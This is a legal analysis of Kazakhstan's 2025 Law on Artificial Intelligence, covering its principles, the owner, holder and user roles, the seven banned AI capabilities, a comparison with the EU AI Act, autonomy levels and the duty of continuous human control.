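# Prohibited AI practices and human control in Kazakhstan's 2025 Law on Artificial Intelligence

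## The law and its seven principles

Kazakhstan's Law No. 230-VIII "On Artificial Intelligence" (the AI Law) sets out in 31 articles how people and organisations may build and run AI systems in the country. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed it on 17 November 2025, and it entered into force on 18 January 2026. Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, call it the first specialised act on AI in the Eurasian Economic Union, a bloc that includes Kazakhstan and Russia. The AI Law sets seven principles, sorts systems by risk and by autonomy, bans systems with any of seven listed capabilities, and creates a state platform for data and computing. Only the Kazakh and Russian texts are authoritative. The English text on the state's legal database is an unofficial translation, and some of its word choices change the meaning.

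Article 1 of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines artificial intelligence as a "functional ability" to imitate human cognitive functions, with results that match or surpass those of human intellectual work. An AI system is an object of information technology that runs on one or more AI models. A model is a software product that can adapt to changing conditions and learn from experience.

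The goals in Article 3 are mostly economic. The law aims to develop AI and encourage its use in order to improve the quality of life and make the economy more efficient. Transparency and security are among four lower-level "objectives", along with attracting investment and supporting research. Four legal scholars at Al-Farabi Kazakh National University object in *The law of the Republic of Kazakhstan «On artificial intelligence»* (Salimgerei, Duysenov and colleagues, 2025) that Article 3 does not aim to limit AI's influence on human thinking, especially that of young people.

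### From the first bill to the 2026 amendments

The AI Law originated in a speech on 11 December 2024, in which President Tokayev called for legislation on the principles of responsible AI use. One reason he gave was the use of high-quality fakes to spread false information (The Astana Times, *President Tokayev Presents Key Steps for Kazakhstan's Digital Transformation*). The bill entered the Mazhilis, the lower house of parliament, on 5 February 2025 (Tengrinews, *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI*). It passed its first reading on 14 May, and the Mazhilis adopted it on 24 September. After 23 October the Senate, the upper house, sent it back with amendments, and a week later the Mazhilis accepted all of them (Kupbayeva, *Kazakhstan's Parliament passes Artificial Intelligence law*). Tokayev signed it on 17 November together with an accompanying law, No. 231-VIII, which amended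 the personal data law and other acts to match it. The AI Law took effect sixty days after official publication.

The Senate did not change the principles, and Articles 4 to 11 of the enacted law match the Mazhilis' September text, *Об искусственном интеллекте*. One Senate amendment requires owners to act immediately to prevent harm, whereas the earlier wording covered only limiting damage. According to Kupbayeva, another made liability insurance compulsory, but Article 24 as enacted leaves insurance to the country's other laws. The same news report lists "national values" among the guiding principles, but Article 4 does not include them.

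Parliament amended the AI Law five months after it took effect, through Law No. 326-VIII of 24 June 2026, a package that also covers personal data and road traffic. Most of the package's personal data provisions came into force on 25 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Kazakhstan new amendments to personal data legislation* (2026). Five passages of the AI Law change:

- the definition of an AI system in Article 1(5)
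- the power to set criteria for what counts as one, in Article 13(1)(6)
- the risk classes in Article 17(1)
- the audit rules in Article 20(1)
- state support in Article 28(1)

The August 2026 copy of the law in Kazakhstan's legal database flags these passages but still prints their old wording. It does not flag the principles or the list of bans.

All five passages use terms from the country's older legislation on information systems and "informatisation", so the changes were probably meant to fit them to the Digital Code, a general statute on digital technology dated 9 January 2026. Chambers' *Artificial intelligence and copyright* expected the Code to enter into force that July. The Institute of Parliamentarism, a research body under the Presidential Administration, had criticised the overlap when the AI law was still a bill. In *Предложения и рекомендации по проектам Законов Республики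 Казахстан «Об искусственном интеллекте»*, it found the bill's relation to the draft Code unclear. It argued that because AI is used in every sector, the rules for AI belonged in the Code or in a single act with common principles for all sectors, but Parliament kept two separate statutes.

### Owner, holder and user

The first bill, the Parliament of Kazakhstan's *Жасанды интеллект туралы*, opened by stating that it governed relations involving AI between state bodies, individuals and legal entities on Kazakhstan's territory. The enacted law has no such sentence, so whom it binds follows mainly from the duties it places on three roles: owner (*sobstvennik*), holder (*vladelets*) and user (*polzovatel*).

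The law gives roles to the owner, holder and user of an AI system but defines only the user, as a person who uses the system for a specific function or task. A reader has to turn to the Civil Code for the other two. The Institute of Parliamentarism pointed out that, under Article 188 of the Code, an owner has the rights to possess, use and dispose of a thing, while a holder has actual possession and need not own it. On this reading, a company that runs a system under a lease would be a holder. The Institute asked parliament to separate the two roles or drop one, because the bill gave them identical rights and duties. Article 15 of the enacted law still does. The English translation renders *vladelets* as "holder" in some articles and "possessor" in others, so a reader without Russian may mistake them for separate roles.

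Owners and holders of an AI system must manage its risks, keep it secure and reliable, and maintain documentation in proportion to its possible effect on people's rights and public order. They must also support users and let them read the user agreement before they start. Users only have to stay within their access rights and follow the safety rules. The law makes no exception for private use, so a student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay is a user, as is a firm that runs its accounts through one.

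The law does not define developers, distributors or the integrators who build a supplier's model into a client's software. Khamidullina and Greshnikov regard this as a serious gap, since a single product may involve a foreign supplier such as OpenAI, a local integrator and a Kazakh owner. Article 8 still makes everyone involved in creating or operating a system answerable according to their role, and Khamidullina and Greshnikov expect courts to hold developers liable on general grounds. They give the example of a bank whose system refuses a loan based on wrong or discriminatory data. Liability might fall on the bank as owner, on the supplier that trained the model, or on both, depending on how the supplier trained it and whether the bank could check its output.

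### What the principles require

Article 4 lists the seven principles, and Articles 5 to 11 take them up one by one. The names below follow the Russian text.

| Article | Principle | Who has to act, according to the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Legality | Participants in AI relations, state bodies and officials |
| 6 | Justice and equality | No one named |
| 7 | Transparency and explainability | No one named |
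| 8 | Responsibility and being subject to control | Owners, holders and users; everyone who creates or operates systems |
| 9 | Priority of human well-being and of free will in decisions | No one named |
| 10 | Data protection and confidentiality | No one named |
| 11 | Safety and security | Owners and holders, for risk management only |

The English translation calls the first principle "legitimacy", but the Russian *zakonnost* means legality, or obedience to the law in force, rather than whether a rule or a government deserves acceptance. The translation of the fourth principle as "responsibility and accountability" contains a more consequential error. The word translated as "accountability" is *podkontrolnost*, the condition of being subject to control. Russian has a separate word for accountability, *podotchyotnost*, which the drafters used in Article 22, on machine-readable forms, so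 their choice in Article 4 looks deliberate. The principle concerns people's control over the system as well as answering for it afterwards. The same mistranslation appears in Tengrinews' *Tokayev signs law on artificial intelligence*.

Article 5 obliges participants in AI relations, state bodies and officials to comply with the Constitution, the AI Law and other legal acts. Salimgerei and colleagues criticise it for leaving out international obligations. Article 2 gives ratified treaties precedence over the AI Law, but Kazakhstan also takes on obligations by accession and approval, and Article 5 mentions none of these.

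Under Article 6, people must create and operate AI systems in a way that ensures fairness and equality and excludes "any discrimination". The grounds include origin, social position, property, sex, race, language, religion, beliefs and place of residence, and the list ends with "any other circumstances". The English text also lists "nationality", but the Russian word, *natsionalnost*, normally means ethnicity rather than citizenship.

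Article 7(1) entitles users to complete information about a system's characteristics and limitations, so that they can use it for its intended purpose. This is closer to a product manual than to an explanation of a particular result. Article 16 gives users the right to an explanation of results that affect their rights, "in the manner prescribed by the user agreement" and by legislation. Since owners and holders set the terms of use, they have considerable control over how much they explain. In *The current state of legal regulation of artificial intelligence*, Rustembekova and Zhagalov (2026) of Buketov University in Karaganda expect commercial secrecy and the complexity of machine learning to obstruct the principle in practice.

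Article 10 makes data protection a condition of operating a system. It prohibits the unlawful collection, storage and distribution of personal data, and it requires measures against unauthorised access. The English translation is wrong here too. Read literally, it requires measures to prevent "the use of high-quality and representative data sets". The Russian is more sensibly read as requiring measures both to prevent unauthorised access and to use such data sets.

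Most of Article 10's content comes from other legislation, which has changed quickly. The accompanying law limited how long a person's consent to data processing lasts, as Usmanova (2025) reported in *Kazakhstan tightens rules on digital assets and data protection*. The new 2026 Constitution guarantees personal data legal protection from unlawful collection and use, including by digital means, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan to Strengthen Protection of Citizens' Personal Data*. The June 2026 package sorted data operators by the number of people in their databases, according to a review on the website of the Astana Hub technology park. Operators with data on 500,000 people or more count as large and must notify the state when they start and stop processing. Biometric data raise an operator by one category, so an operator with a face-recognition database of 20,000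 people must also notify the state.

Article 11 sets three requirements. First, people must build and run AI systems to a standard of safety and reliability that rules out any "unforeseen consequences or abuse". Second, the systems' results must comply with Kazakhstan's legislation. Third, owners and holders must manage risks and take measures to eliminate threats. The Institute of Parliamentarism objected to the second requirement, arguing that people in Kazakhstan freely use foreign platforms, which a national law does not reach. It proposed making anyone who uses, deploys or distributes a foreign system in Kazakhstan responsible for its results. Article 21(5) of the enacted law instead places that responsibility on owners and holders, wherever they are, so the problem with foreign platforms remains.

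### Whether the principles bind

Article 4 requires "state regulation" of AI relations to rest on the seven principles. Taken alone, it guides the officials who write the detailed rules but gives companies nothing specific to comply with. The articles that follow go further. Articles 6 and 11 use the Russian *dolzhny* ("must"), Article 10 sets a condition for operating a system, and Article 11(3) states that owners and holders "are obliged" to manage risk. Khamidullina and Greshnikov accordingly read the law as expressly prohibiting discriminatory practices. They write that people alleging discrimination previously had to rely on general principles of legislation, which made violations harder to prove.

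The wording supports them, but a duty also needs someone to perform it and a consequence for failure. Article 6 does not specify who must follow the principles. Article 30 provides only that violations entail the liability that other laws establish, so a breach of a principle leads to a fine only where the Code of Administrative Offences contains a matching offence. The principles may be more useful in claims for compensation under the Civil Code. A claimant ordinarily has to prove an unlawful act, fault and a causal link, and a breach of Article 6 or Article 10 could supply the unlawful act. The claimant would still have to prove fault, and Khamidullina and Greshnikov consider it "virtually impossible" under current law to prove the fault of a particular programmer or owner when a machine-learning system causes the harm.

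Article 11(1) is hard to apply as a strict duty because hardly any AI system can exclude unforeseen consequences, especially one built on models that adapt and learn from experience, as Article 1 defines them. The Institute of Parliamentarism made a similar point about the duty to inform people of the consequences of automated decisions, arguing that nobody can always predict all of them when the models are self-learning. Article 18, on risk management, is more realistic. It requires owners and holders to identify "known and predicted" risks, assess foreseeable misuse and update the assessment at least once a year. A regulator that read Article 11(1) literally could find almost any system in breach. It would be more workable to treat the provision as an aim and judge owners by whether they carried out the steps in Article 18, though the text does not require this milder reading.

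After the first reading, the law firm GRATA International called most of the bill's norms "largely declarative" in Legal 500's *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan "On Artificial Intelligence"*. It complained that the bill did not explain how risk management or supervision would work in practice. It contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act, which specifies what the technical file of a high-risk system must contain, including how the developer collected, cleaned and labelled the data.

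The final text addresses this only in part. It requires the yearly risk update and immediate action when a risk of a banned capability appears, and it lists what an audit must examine. The definitions still have all the gaps that GRATA found. They do not define a developer, distinguish an owner from a holder, or treat personal use separately. The Institute of Parliamentarism had asked for a liability mechanism in Article 8, but Parliament instead inserted the words "established by the laws of the Republic of Kazakhstan", which leave liability to other statutes.

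Kazakh scholars disagree about whether the AI Law is a framework law. According to Rustembekova and Zhagalov, Nikolay Turetskiy of the Institute of Legislation and Legal Information denies that it is merely a framework and sees it as an independent system of regulation for a new field. They themselves consider it "primarily of a framework nature" and think the old complaint about declarative rules still applies, because the state has not built the procedures and independent checks needed to apply the principles. Turetskiy's view fits the chapter on AI systems, with its bans, risk classes and audits, better than it fits the principles. The AI Law names no body to which a person can complain about a suspected breach of Article 6, and it contains no test for discrimination and no rule on the burden of proof.

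## The seven prohibited capabilities

Article 17(3) of the AI Law prohibits creating or operating an AI system in Kazakhstan if it has any of seven "functional capabilities". The descriptions below follow the English text published by the Republic of Kazakhstan, corrected against the Russian.

| Item | Capability | Conditions | Exception in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manipulation | The method distorts behaviour, and either limits conscious choice or forces decisions that may do harm | None |
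| 2 | Exploiting vulnerability | Someone aims to harm the person or put them at risk of harm | None |
| 3 | Social scoring | The system assesses and classifies people over a period, by social behaviour or personal characteristics | Cases provided for by law |
| 4 | Unlawful handling of personal data | The collection or processing breaches personal data legislation | None here, but the personal data law has its own |
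| 5 | Biometric classification | The system infers race, politics or religion, or sorts people by other criteria in order to discriminate | None |
| 6 | Detecting emotions | The person has not consented | Cases provided for by law |
| 7 | Forbidden outputs | Another law prohibits the output | None |

Exceptions to the bans on social scoring and emotion detection require a statute, so a ministry cannot create an exception by order. The Russian text of these exceptions uses *zakony* (statutes), whereas item 4 uses *zakonodatelstvo* (legislation), which also includes government and ministerial orders. The English list in Khamidullina and Greshnikov uses "legislation" for both exceptions, which makes them look wider than they are.

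Article 17(3) covers AI systems without qualification, so the bans apply whatever a system's risk class or degree of autonomy. Some online platforms appear to assume otherwise. GRATA International's *Digital Compliance 2026* describes how a shop might reason that its recommendation feed is a low-autonomy system, because the customer makes the final click, and that the bans are meant for more autonomous systems. GRATA rejects this classification because the human who makes the final choice has to be an operator on the owner's side, and no employee can approve a feed that appears within milliseconds. Even if the classification were right, the bans would still apply to the feed.

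### Capability and use

Because the bans apply to what a system can do, a general chatbot is a difficult case. Suppose a user pastes in a colleague's email and asks whether the colleague is angry. The chatbot can give a plausible answer without the colleague's consent, and the ban on detecting emotions is not limited to faces or voices. Read literally, the law forbids anyone to operate that chatbot in Kazakhstan, even if nobody asks it such a question. Read the same way, item 7 would forbid operating an image generator that could produce an illegal picture.

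Several parts of the law weigh against such a literal reading. Items 2 and 5 refer to a purpose, which only the people who build or use a system can have. Article 18(2) requires immediate action against a prohibited capability, but it lists suspension and shutdown only as examples, so a milder response is apparently allowed. If merely having the ability made a system illegal, shutting it down would be the only lawful response. The literal reading would also defeat the law's stated goal of encouraging the use of AI. However, Article 20 requires auditors to check for the presence of prohibited capabilities, which suggests an inspection of the software itself.

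GRATA raised this problem in its Legal 500 commentary on the 2025 bill, writing that many systems already in use in Kazakhstan partly had the listed functions and that the bill contained no criteria for deciding which could stay. The enacted law contains none either. A workable test would prohibit a system if its owner designed or offers it for the prohibited function, or knows that people use it that way and does nothing. The general chatbot would be allowed. A call-centre product built on the same model to rate each caller's anger would be prohibited unless the callers had consented. However, the statute does not contain this test, so an owner who relies on it takes a risk.

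### Manipulation and vulnerability

The manipulation ban covers "subconscious, manipulative or other methods" that distort a person's behaviour. The seven items in the Mazhilis' September text correspond to the enacted ones, and in its Russian version the harm requirement applies only to decisions that the person is forced to make. A regulator could therefore argue that a method which impairs someone's judgement is illegal even if it harms nobody.

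Parliament's copy of the February 2025 bill set a higher threshold. The method had to distort behaviour "substantially", and the harm clause mentioned life, health and property. The Mazhilis had removed both by September. Without a threshold, manipulation is hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. For example, a countdown timer on a shopping site influences behaviour and leaves the customer less time to think. A court would probably hold that "distort" means more than "influence", but it would have to decide for itself how much more.

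The vulnerability ban in item 2 covers the exploitation of weaknesses due to age, disability, social position or "any other circumstances", but the Russian text requires that someone exploit them *s tselyu*, with the aim of causing harm or a threat of harm. It probably does not cover a betting app that identifies customers with signs of addiction and sends them offers late at night, if the company's aim is revenue and the harm is a foreseeable side effect. The manipulation ban, which does not require intent, might cover this conduct.

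### Social scoring and the bank's credit score

The third ban covers assessing and classifying individuals or groups over a certain period, based on their social behaviour or their "known, assumed or predicted personal characteristics". The ban applies even if the score harms no one and no one uses it unfairly.

Suppose a bank's model uses three years of a customer's repayments and salary payments to place the customer in one of five risk bands. The model assesses and classifies an individual, and three years is a "certain period" on the most natural reading. Whether repaying a loan is *social* behaviour is debatable, but the ban also covers known and predicted personal characteristics. Income is a known characteristic, and the likelihood of default is arguably a predicted one. On the wording alone, then, the credit score falls under the ban. The bank could not defend itself by showing that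 the score was accurate or its refusal to lend reasonable, because the definition includes neither test. The customer's consent would not help either, because it is a defence for emotion detection but not for scoring.

The bank would therefore need a statute. A law that required lenders to assess borrowers' ability to pay, or that regulated credit scores, would probably be enough, since the exception requires only that a law provide for the case. A law that merely allowed banks to store repayment records would provide weaker support. A bank's internal policy or a regulator's order would not count.

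The ban can also be read more narrowly, as covering general ratings of a person's conduct or worth but not assessments made for a single commercial purpose. Practising lawyers seem to assume something like this. Khamidullina and Greshnikov give the use of a consumer chatbot for credit scoring as an example of an owner's fault, and they locate the fault in choosing the wrong technology, which would be odd if all AI credit scoring were illegal. The narrower reading is more sensible, but nothing in the text confines the ban to it, so an express exemption for credit scoring would be safer for lenders. The narrower reading would also give less protection to a bank that scored applicants by their friends or social media posts.

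Under the exception, Parliament can also authorise an official rating of citizens or families by ordinary statute, and Article 17(3) sets no conditions for such a statute.

### Personal data and biometric classification

Under the fourth ban, an AI system that breaches personal data legislation also breaches the AI Law. The personal data law, for example, allows data to be collected only for specific, lawful purposes fixed in advance and forbids processing more data than those purposes need. Any system that can process personal data can process it unlawfully, so the ban has to refer to what a system actually does rather than what it is capable of doing. The wording still does not distinguish a system built on stolen records from one that keeps using a single customer's data after consent has expired.

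The exceptions to the fourth ban come from the personal data law. Article 9 of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Personal Data and their Protection* (2013) lets law enforcement bodies, courts, tax authorities and journalists, among others, process data without consent. Article 3(3) excludes intelligence, counterintelligence and "operational and search activity" (the investigative work of police and security agencies) from the law entirely. An AI system used for these activities cannot breach the personal data law, so the fourth ban does not cover it.

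The fifth ban concerns classifying people by biometric data. The English translation suggests that it applies only when the purpose is discriminatory. The Russian can also be read as prohibiting two things, classifying people to draw conclusions about their race, political views or religion, and classifying them by any other criterion in order to discriminate. The Kazakh wording of the February bill supports this two-part reading, since it places the discriminatory purpose directly beside the "other circumstances". On the two-part reading, a shop camera that guessed customers' race for marketing statistics would be illegal without proof that the shop meant to discriminate, which the other reading would require.

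The scope of the fifth ban also depends on what counts as biometric data. The personal data law limits the term to physiological and biological features that can establish a person's identity. An annotated Russian edition of the law lists an official letter of May 2024 in which the ministry's information security committee said that behavioural features are not biometric data. If the AI Law uses the term in the same sense, software that infers someone's religion from how they walk or type falls outside the fifth ban, although it may still count as social scoring.

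### Emotions and forbidden outputs

The AI Law permits emotion detection with consent but does not define consent. Under the personal data law, a person can consent in writing, through an official or private consent service, or in another form that lets the operator confirm receipt. If the same standard applies here, a recorded message announcing that a call may be analysed would not be enough unless the caller agreed in a traceable way. The provision does not require that the person be free to refuse. An employer could ask staff to sign a consent clause, and employees who feared for their jobs would have little choice but to agree.

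The seventh ban adds almost nothing to what other laws prohibit. The English text bans the creation and distribution of "results of artificial intelligence systems prohibited by the laws", which could mean the results of prohibited systems, but in the Russian, "prohibited" clearly describes the results. The first bill referred to outputs prohibited by *legislation*. The later text refers to *laws*, so a ministerial order can no longer widen the ban.

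Under Article 1, "results" include decisions and actions as well as information, so the seventh ban could cover an automated agent that carries out an illegal transaction. The ban does not cover all deepfakes (realistic imitations of a person or event), because Article 21 permits people to distribute synthetic images, video, audio and text that carry a machine-readable mark and a warning that users can perceive. It is less clear whether an unlabelled deepfake is a prohibited result, because Article 21 restricts its distribution but does not prohibit making it.

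### The two biometric bans that parliament removed

The February 2025 bill banned fully autonomous systems and eight functions, two of which are missing from the enacted list. One was creating or expanding recognition databases by untargeted extraction of personal data, including people's images, from the internet or CCTV recordings. The other was real-time remote biometric identification in public places, except in cases set by law. Tengrinews reported the real-time ban when the bill reached the Mazhilis, which may be why some descriptions of the law still include it. By September the Mazhilis had dropped both bans, replacing the database ban with the general ban on unlawful data handling.

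The rules on data scraping and biometric identification moved to the personal data law. The Republic of Kazakhstan's accompanying law, *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), added them as paragraphs 11 and 12 of that law's Article 7. Paragraph 11 prohibits collecting or processing personal data to create or expand databases through untargeted extraction from publicly available sources. Paragraph 12 limits the purposes for which anyone may use biometric identification in public places. Item 4 of the AI Law's list also prohibits any AI system that breaches either paragraph.

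Paragraph 11 is wider than the bill because it protects all personal data and applies to any database, whether or not the owner uses it to recognise people. It is narrower because it omits CCTV recordings, and footage that a shop or the police keep to themselves is hardly a publicly available source. Someone who built a face database from such footage would not breach paragraph 11 but would still have to comply with the ordinary rules on consent and purpose.

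The key word, *netselevoe*, is also ambiguous. It can mean "untargeted", as in the indiscriminate copying of every photograph on a website, or "for a purpose other than the intended one", which is how the AI Law uses it in Article 18, on foreseeable misuse. A company could collect photographs of a chosen group, such as the lawyers of Almaty, if the word has the first meaning. Under the second, the company would have to show that its database matched the purpose for which the lawyers had published their pictures. Khamidullina and Greshnikov translate the word as "non-targeted", which fits the wording of the first bill.

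As the law stood in January 2026, Article 7(5) let third parties collect and reuse lawfully published data if they linked to the source. Since 25 August 2026, however, a person who publishes their own data does not automatically consent to further collection or processing, according to Morgan Lewis' *Republic of Kazakhstan Data Protection Law* (2026). The June 2026 amendments also list a facial image and a facial template among the identifiers of personal data, according to Baker McKenzie. A company that copies pictures of faces from social networks would now find it hard to argue that the pictures are not personal data or that the people who posted them had agreed.

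### Facial recognition in public places

Paragraph 12 is much weaker than the ban it replaced. The February bill would have allowed real-time identification only where a statute provided for it. Paragraph 12 permits the use of biometric technology in public to protect the constitutional order, public order, people's rights and freedoms, or the population's health and morals. It also permits use for any other lawful purpose if the person consents. Public order alone covers almost all police work. The paragraph does not require a serious crime, a court's permission or a time limit, and it does not restrict the technology to state bodies. A shopping centre that matched visitors' faces against a list of suspected shoplifters could claim to be protecting public order.

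Paragraph 12 covers more than the bill did in one respect, because it applies to biometric data already collected and so also limits later searches through recordings. Yet police searching for a suspect during operational-search activity may not have to meet even this purpose test, because the personal data law does not apply to such activity.

The police already use the technology on a large scale. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Kazakhstan's AI integration in criminal justice*, the country had about 1.36 to 1.4 million surveillance cameras in late 2024, at least 19,000 of them with AI functions. They send data in real time to centres staffed by police officers. Police reportedly identified and detained more than 500 wanted people through the Safe City system between June 2024 and June 2025. The system also helped them arrest 76 wanted people and find missing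 people at the 2024 World Nomad Games in Astana. The president also signed an amendment that bans people from wearing clothing that interferes with facial recognition in public, with some exceptions. A general ban on real-time identification would have forced parliament to find or write a statutory basis for this system, which may help explain why the ban disappeared.

The Digital Code could impose a stricter standard. It entered into force on 12 July 2026, according to Moore Kazakhstan's *Digital Code of the Republic of Kazakhstan*, and it prevails over other laws on the digital environment where they conflict. Article 5(1) of the Digital Code (2026) allows limits on human rights for nearly the same purposes as paragraph 12, but only by statute and only to the extent necessary. The Code also restricts biometric identification to cases explicitly defined by law, according to the Government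 of Kazakhstan's *President Signs the Digital Code of Kazakhstan*. A person identified by a camera could argue that the police must show necessity as well as a permitted purpose. The police could reply that paragraph 12 is itself the statute that defines the case, but this would not show that the identification was necessary.

### Comparison with Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Khamidullina and Greshnikov consider the seven bans broadly consistent with European rules. Most cover the same subjects, but the conditions differ. The EU also prohibits selling, deploying or using systems for specified practices, which makes it easier to handle a general model that could be misused.

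| Subject | Kazakhstan | EU AI Act, Article 5, as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | No threshold for distortion; harm not clearly required | Material distortion, with significant harm caused or reasonably likely |
| Vulnerability | Aim of causing harm; any circumstances | Harmful effect is enough; age, disability, or social or economic situation |
| Social scoring | Any scoring within the definition, unless a statute provides for it | Only if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to detriment in an unrelated context |
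| Predicting crime | No separate ban | Predictions about a person based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Untargeted collection | In the personal data law; all personal data from public sources | Facial images from the internet or CCTV, for face-recognition databases |
| Biometric classification | Race, politics and religion; other criteria if used to discriminate | Also trade union membership, philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation; no discriminatory purpose needed |
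| Emotions | Everywhere, unless the person consents or a statute provides for it | Workplaces and education only, even with consent; medical and safety exceptions |
| Real-time identification in public | Broad purpose limit in the personal data law | Police use banned except for three narrow sets of aims, with prior authorisation |
| Forbidden outputs | Any output that a statute prohibits | No general equivalent |

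EU law would be clearer for the bank in the earlier example. The AI Act classes assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so a lender may use such a system if it meets the requirements for documentation, data quality and human oversight. Unlike the EU, Kazakhstan has no specific ban on predicting crime, but software that rated residents by their likelihood of offending would assess them by a predicted characteristic, and the police would need a statute to use it.

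## Human control and highly autonomous systems

The February 2025 bill would have banned creating "fully autonomous" AI systems in Kazakhstan or putting them into circulation. Tengrinews reported the ban in its headline. The Mazhilis' September text no longer contained it, but some summaries of the law still repeat it. Article 17(2) of the enacted law sorts systems into low, medium and high autonomy, and leaves the "specifics" of creating and operating high-autonomy systems to other statutes.

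| Level | First bill, February 2025 | Enacted law, Article 17(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Assistants: only the user takes final decisions | Low: the system offers recommendations, forecasts or options, and a person always makes the final choice |
| Middle | Semi-autonomous: the system decides within preset parameters, and whoever gave it that power can intervene | Medium: the system decides, and a person can still correct or cancel the decision |
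| Highest | Fully autonomous: the system decides regardless of preset parameters, and its owner or holder cannot control it (banned) | High: the system decides, and correction or cancellation by a person is "completely excluded or technically impossible" (left to statutes) |

The two definitions in the bottom row cover different systems. The first bill's definition depended on the owner's control over the system as a whole, whereas the enacted law's depends on whether a person can reverse the system's decisions. For example, a software agent that makes cryptocurrency payments within a daily limit would not have been fully autonomous under the bill, because its owner set the limit and can switch the agent off at any time. But nobody can cancel a payment once the network has confirmed it, so the agent arguably has high autonomy under Article 17(2).

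Article 17(2) does not specify who assigns the level. Presumably owners and holders are meant to, since they assign the risk class under Article 17(1). Article 17(2) also does not specify how soon a correction must be possible, which matters for any system that acts faster than a person can react.

### Whether high-autonomy systems need a statute first

Yekaterina Smyshlyaeva, a Mazhilis deputy who worked on the bill, explained the provision to the Senate on 23 October 2025. Senator Sovetbek Medebaev had mentioned a Yandex robot that blocked a government motorcade and asked who is responsible for AI built into machines. According to the Senate's transcript, *Сенат отырысы* (2025), Smyshlyaeva replied that high-autonomy systems were not yet common in Kazakhstan and that only statutes could regulate them. She said the country would need a statute to put driverless vehicles on its streets, because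 they are highly autonomous. She added that no universal approach was possible because the right rules depend on the industry.

Her answer suggests that nobody may create or operate a high-autonomy system until parliament passes a statute for that kind of system. On this reading, parliament replaced a permanent ban with a conditional one. The alternative reading is that high-autonomy systems are already lawful, because Article 17(3) does not list them among the prohibited capabilities, and that a future statute would only add special rules.

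The text fits the second reading better. The Russian word for "specifics", *osobennosti*, normally introduces special rules for something that is already allowed. When the drafters wanted a ban, they wrote "are prohibited", as they did in the next paragraph. Article 8(1) of Kazakhstan's Digital Code also allows digital technologies to be created and used freely unless the Code or another statute provides otherwise.

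The first reading would also cover much ordinary software. An AI assistant that sends emails without asking for approval takes decisions that nobody can undo, and parliament probably did not mean to forbid such assistants until a statute on email is passed. But the second reading conflicts with the explanation that the Senate heard before it voted, so an owner would be safer redesigning the system, where possible, than relying on that reading. For example, a bank could move its system from high to medium autonomy by holding every AI-initiated transfer for an hour so that an employee could stop it.

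### The driverless car

Driverless cars, Smyshlyaeva's own example, are a hard case for the definition. In August 2026 the ministry responsible for AI announced rules for testing them, with a three-year pilot in Astana, its satellite town Kosshy, and Almaty. China News Service's *哈萨克斯坦出台无人驾驶汽车测试规定* (2026) reports that a car with conditional automation needs a person ready to take over, while a highly automated car may drive with nobody at the wheel as long as a remote operator monitors it. Every test car must also have a data recorder, video cameras and a device that shuts down the self-driving system in an emergency.

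Suppose such a car pulls out to overtake a bus and the remote operator presses the stop button. Whether the operator has "corrected or cancelled" the car's decision depends on what counts as a decision. If it is the manoeuvre, the car has usually finished it before the operator can react, so correction is technically impossible and the car has high autonomy. If it is the journey or the route, the operator can cancel it at any moment and the car has medium autonomy. The words "completely excluded" favour medium autonomy, because an operator who can stop the car can cancel at least some of its decisions. Every car the test rules permit would then fall outside the class Smyshlyaeva had put it in. A car that lost its connection in a tunnel would be harder to classify, since nobody outside it could intervene for a minute or two.

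This uncertainty now matters little for cars, because parliament has passed a statute. The June 2026 package that amended the AI Law also created a legal framework for self-driving vehicles, autonomous air taxis and automated trains, according to the Aviation Administration of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Adopts New Road Safety Amendments Including Regulations for Autonomous Transport* (2026). A strict reader of Article 17(2) could still object that government bodies, not parliament, issued the test rules that require a remote operator and a shut-off device.

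Kazakhstan is allowing driverless cars onto its roads gradually. New traffic rules restrict them to special zones and regulate how they interact with the police, as Ak Zhaiyk's *Как полицейские будут останавливать беспилотники* (2026) reported in November. A driverless taxi service is due to start in 2027, according to Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Plans to Launch Driverless Taxi Service in 2027* (2026). The June package has no comparable framework for high-autonomy systems in finance, industry or the home, so the choice between the two readings still matters for those systems.

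### The duty of continuous control

Article 8 applies to every AI system, whatever its autonomy. In the first bill's Russian text, a system "must always remain under the control" of its owner, holder and user, to an extent that depended on their role. The enacted version instead requires the owner, holder "and/or" user to ensure continuous control over the system at all stages of its life cycle, to an extent and in a manner that depend on their role. A regulator can now point to someone who has failed in a duty, whereas the bill only described the condition a system had to be in. The words "and/or" also suggest that the three need not all exercise control at once.

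The Institute of Parliamentarism had criticised the draft for not explaining what control meant or what levels of it there might be. It pointed out that owners and developers can configure, monitor and update a system, but an ordinary user cannot intervene in its algorithms and can only change the settings on offer. It also noted that many systems run automatically, and argued that a lack of constant control over them should not count as a violation. It recommended setting owners' duties according to the system's level of autonomy.

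Parliament adopted little of this. The enacted law still does not define control, and the new wording makes the obligation more explicit, although the Institute had objected to making control an obligation at all. Parliament rewrote the autonomy levels but did not connect them to Article 8, so on paper the owner of a spell-checker has the same duty as the operator of a driverless taxi. Only users are somewhat better off. The draft already tied control to role, and the "and/or" makes it easier to argue that someone who only types questions into a chatbot has no duty to supervise it.

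The duty becomes workable if the other articles define each role's share of it. An owner or holder would exercise control by protecting the system from failures, updating the risk assessment and suspending the system when necessary. A user would exercise it by staying within the access rights and following the safety rules. "Continuous" would then mean that a responsible person can always step in, even if nobody is watching. A shop could leave a fraud filter running overnight if an alarm reached an employee who could switch it off. This interpretation is sensible, but Article 8 does not state it, and a strict inspector could require more.

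Article 8 refers to control over the *system*. If it required control over every decision, no highly autonomous system could comply, which would in effect restore the deleted ban on fully autonomous systems. The owner of the payment agent controls it by setting its limit and being able to turn it off, even though each payment is final. An owner who could neither correct nor stop a system would have no control over it and would be in breach. The first bill described fully autonomous systems in similar terms, so part of the deleted ban arguably survives in Article 8.

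### Well-being and free will

Article 9 treats human beings and their lives, rights and freedoms as the highest value in creating and operating AI systems. It also requires that people's autonomy and free will "in decision-making" be preserved. The first bill did not mention life and required only measures to preserve autonomy and free will. The enacted text is stricter because it requires the result, but it does not specify who must achieve it or how to measure it.

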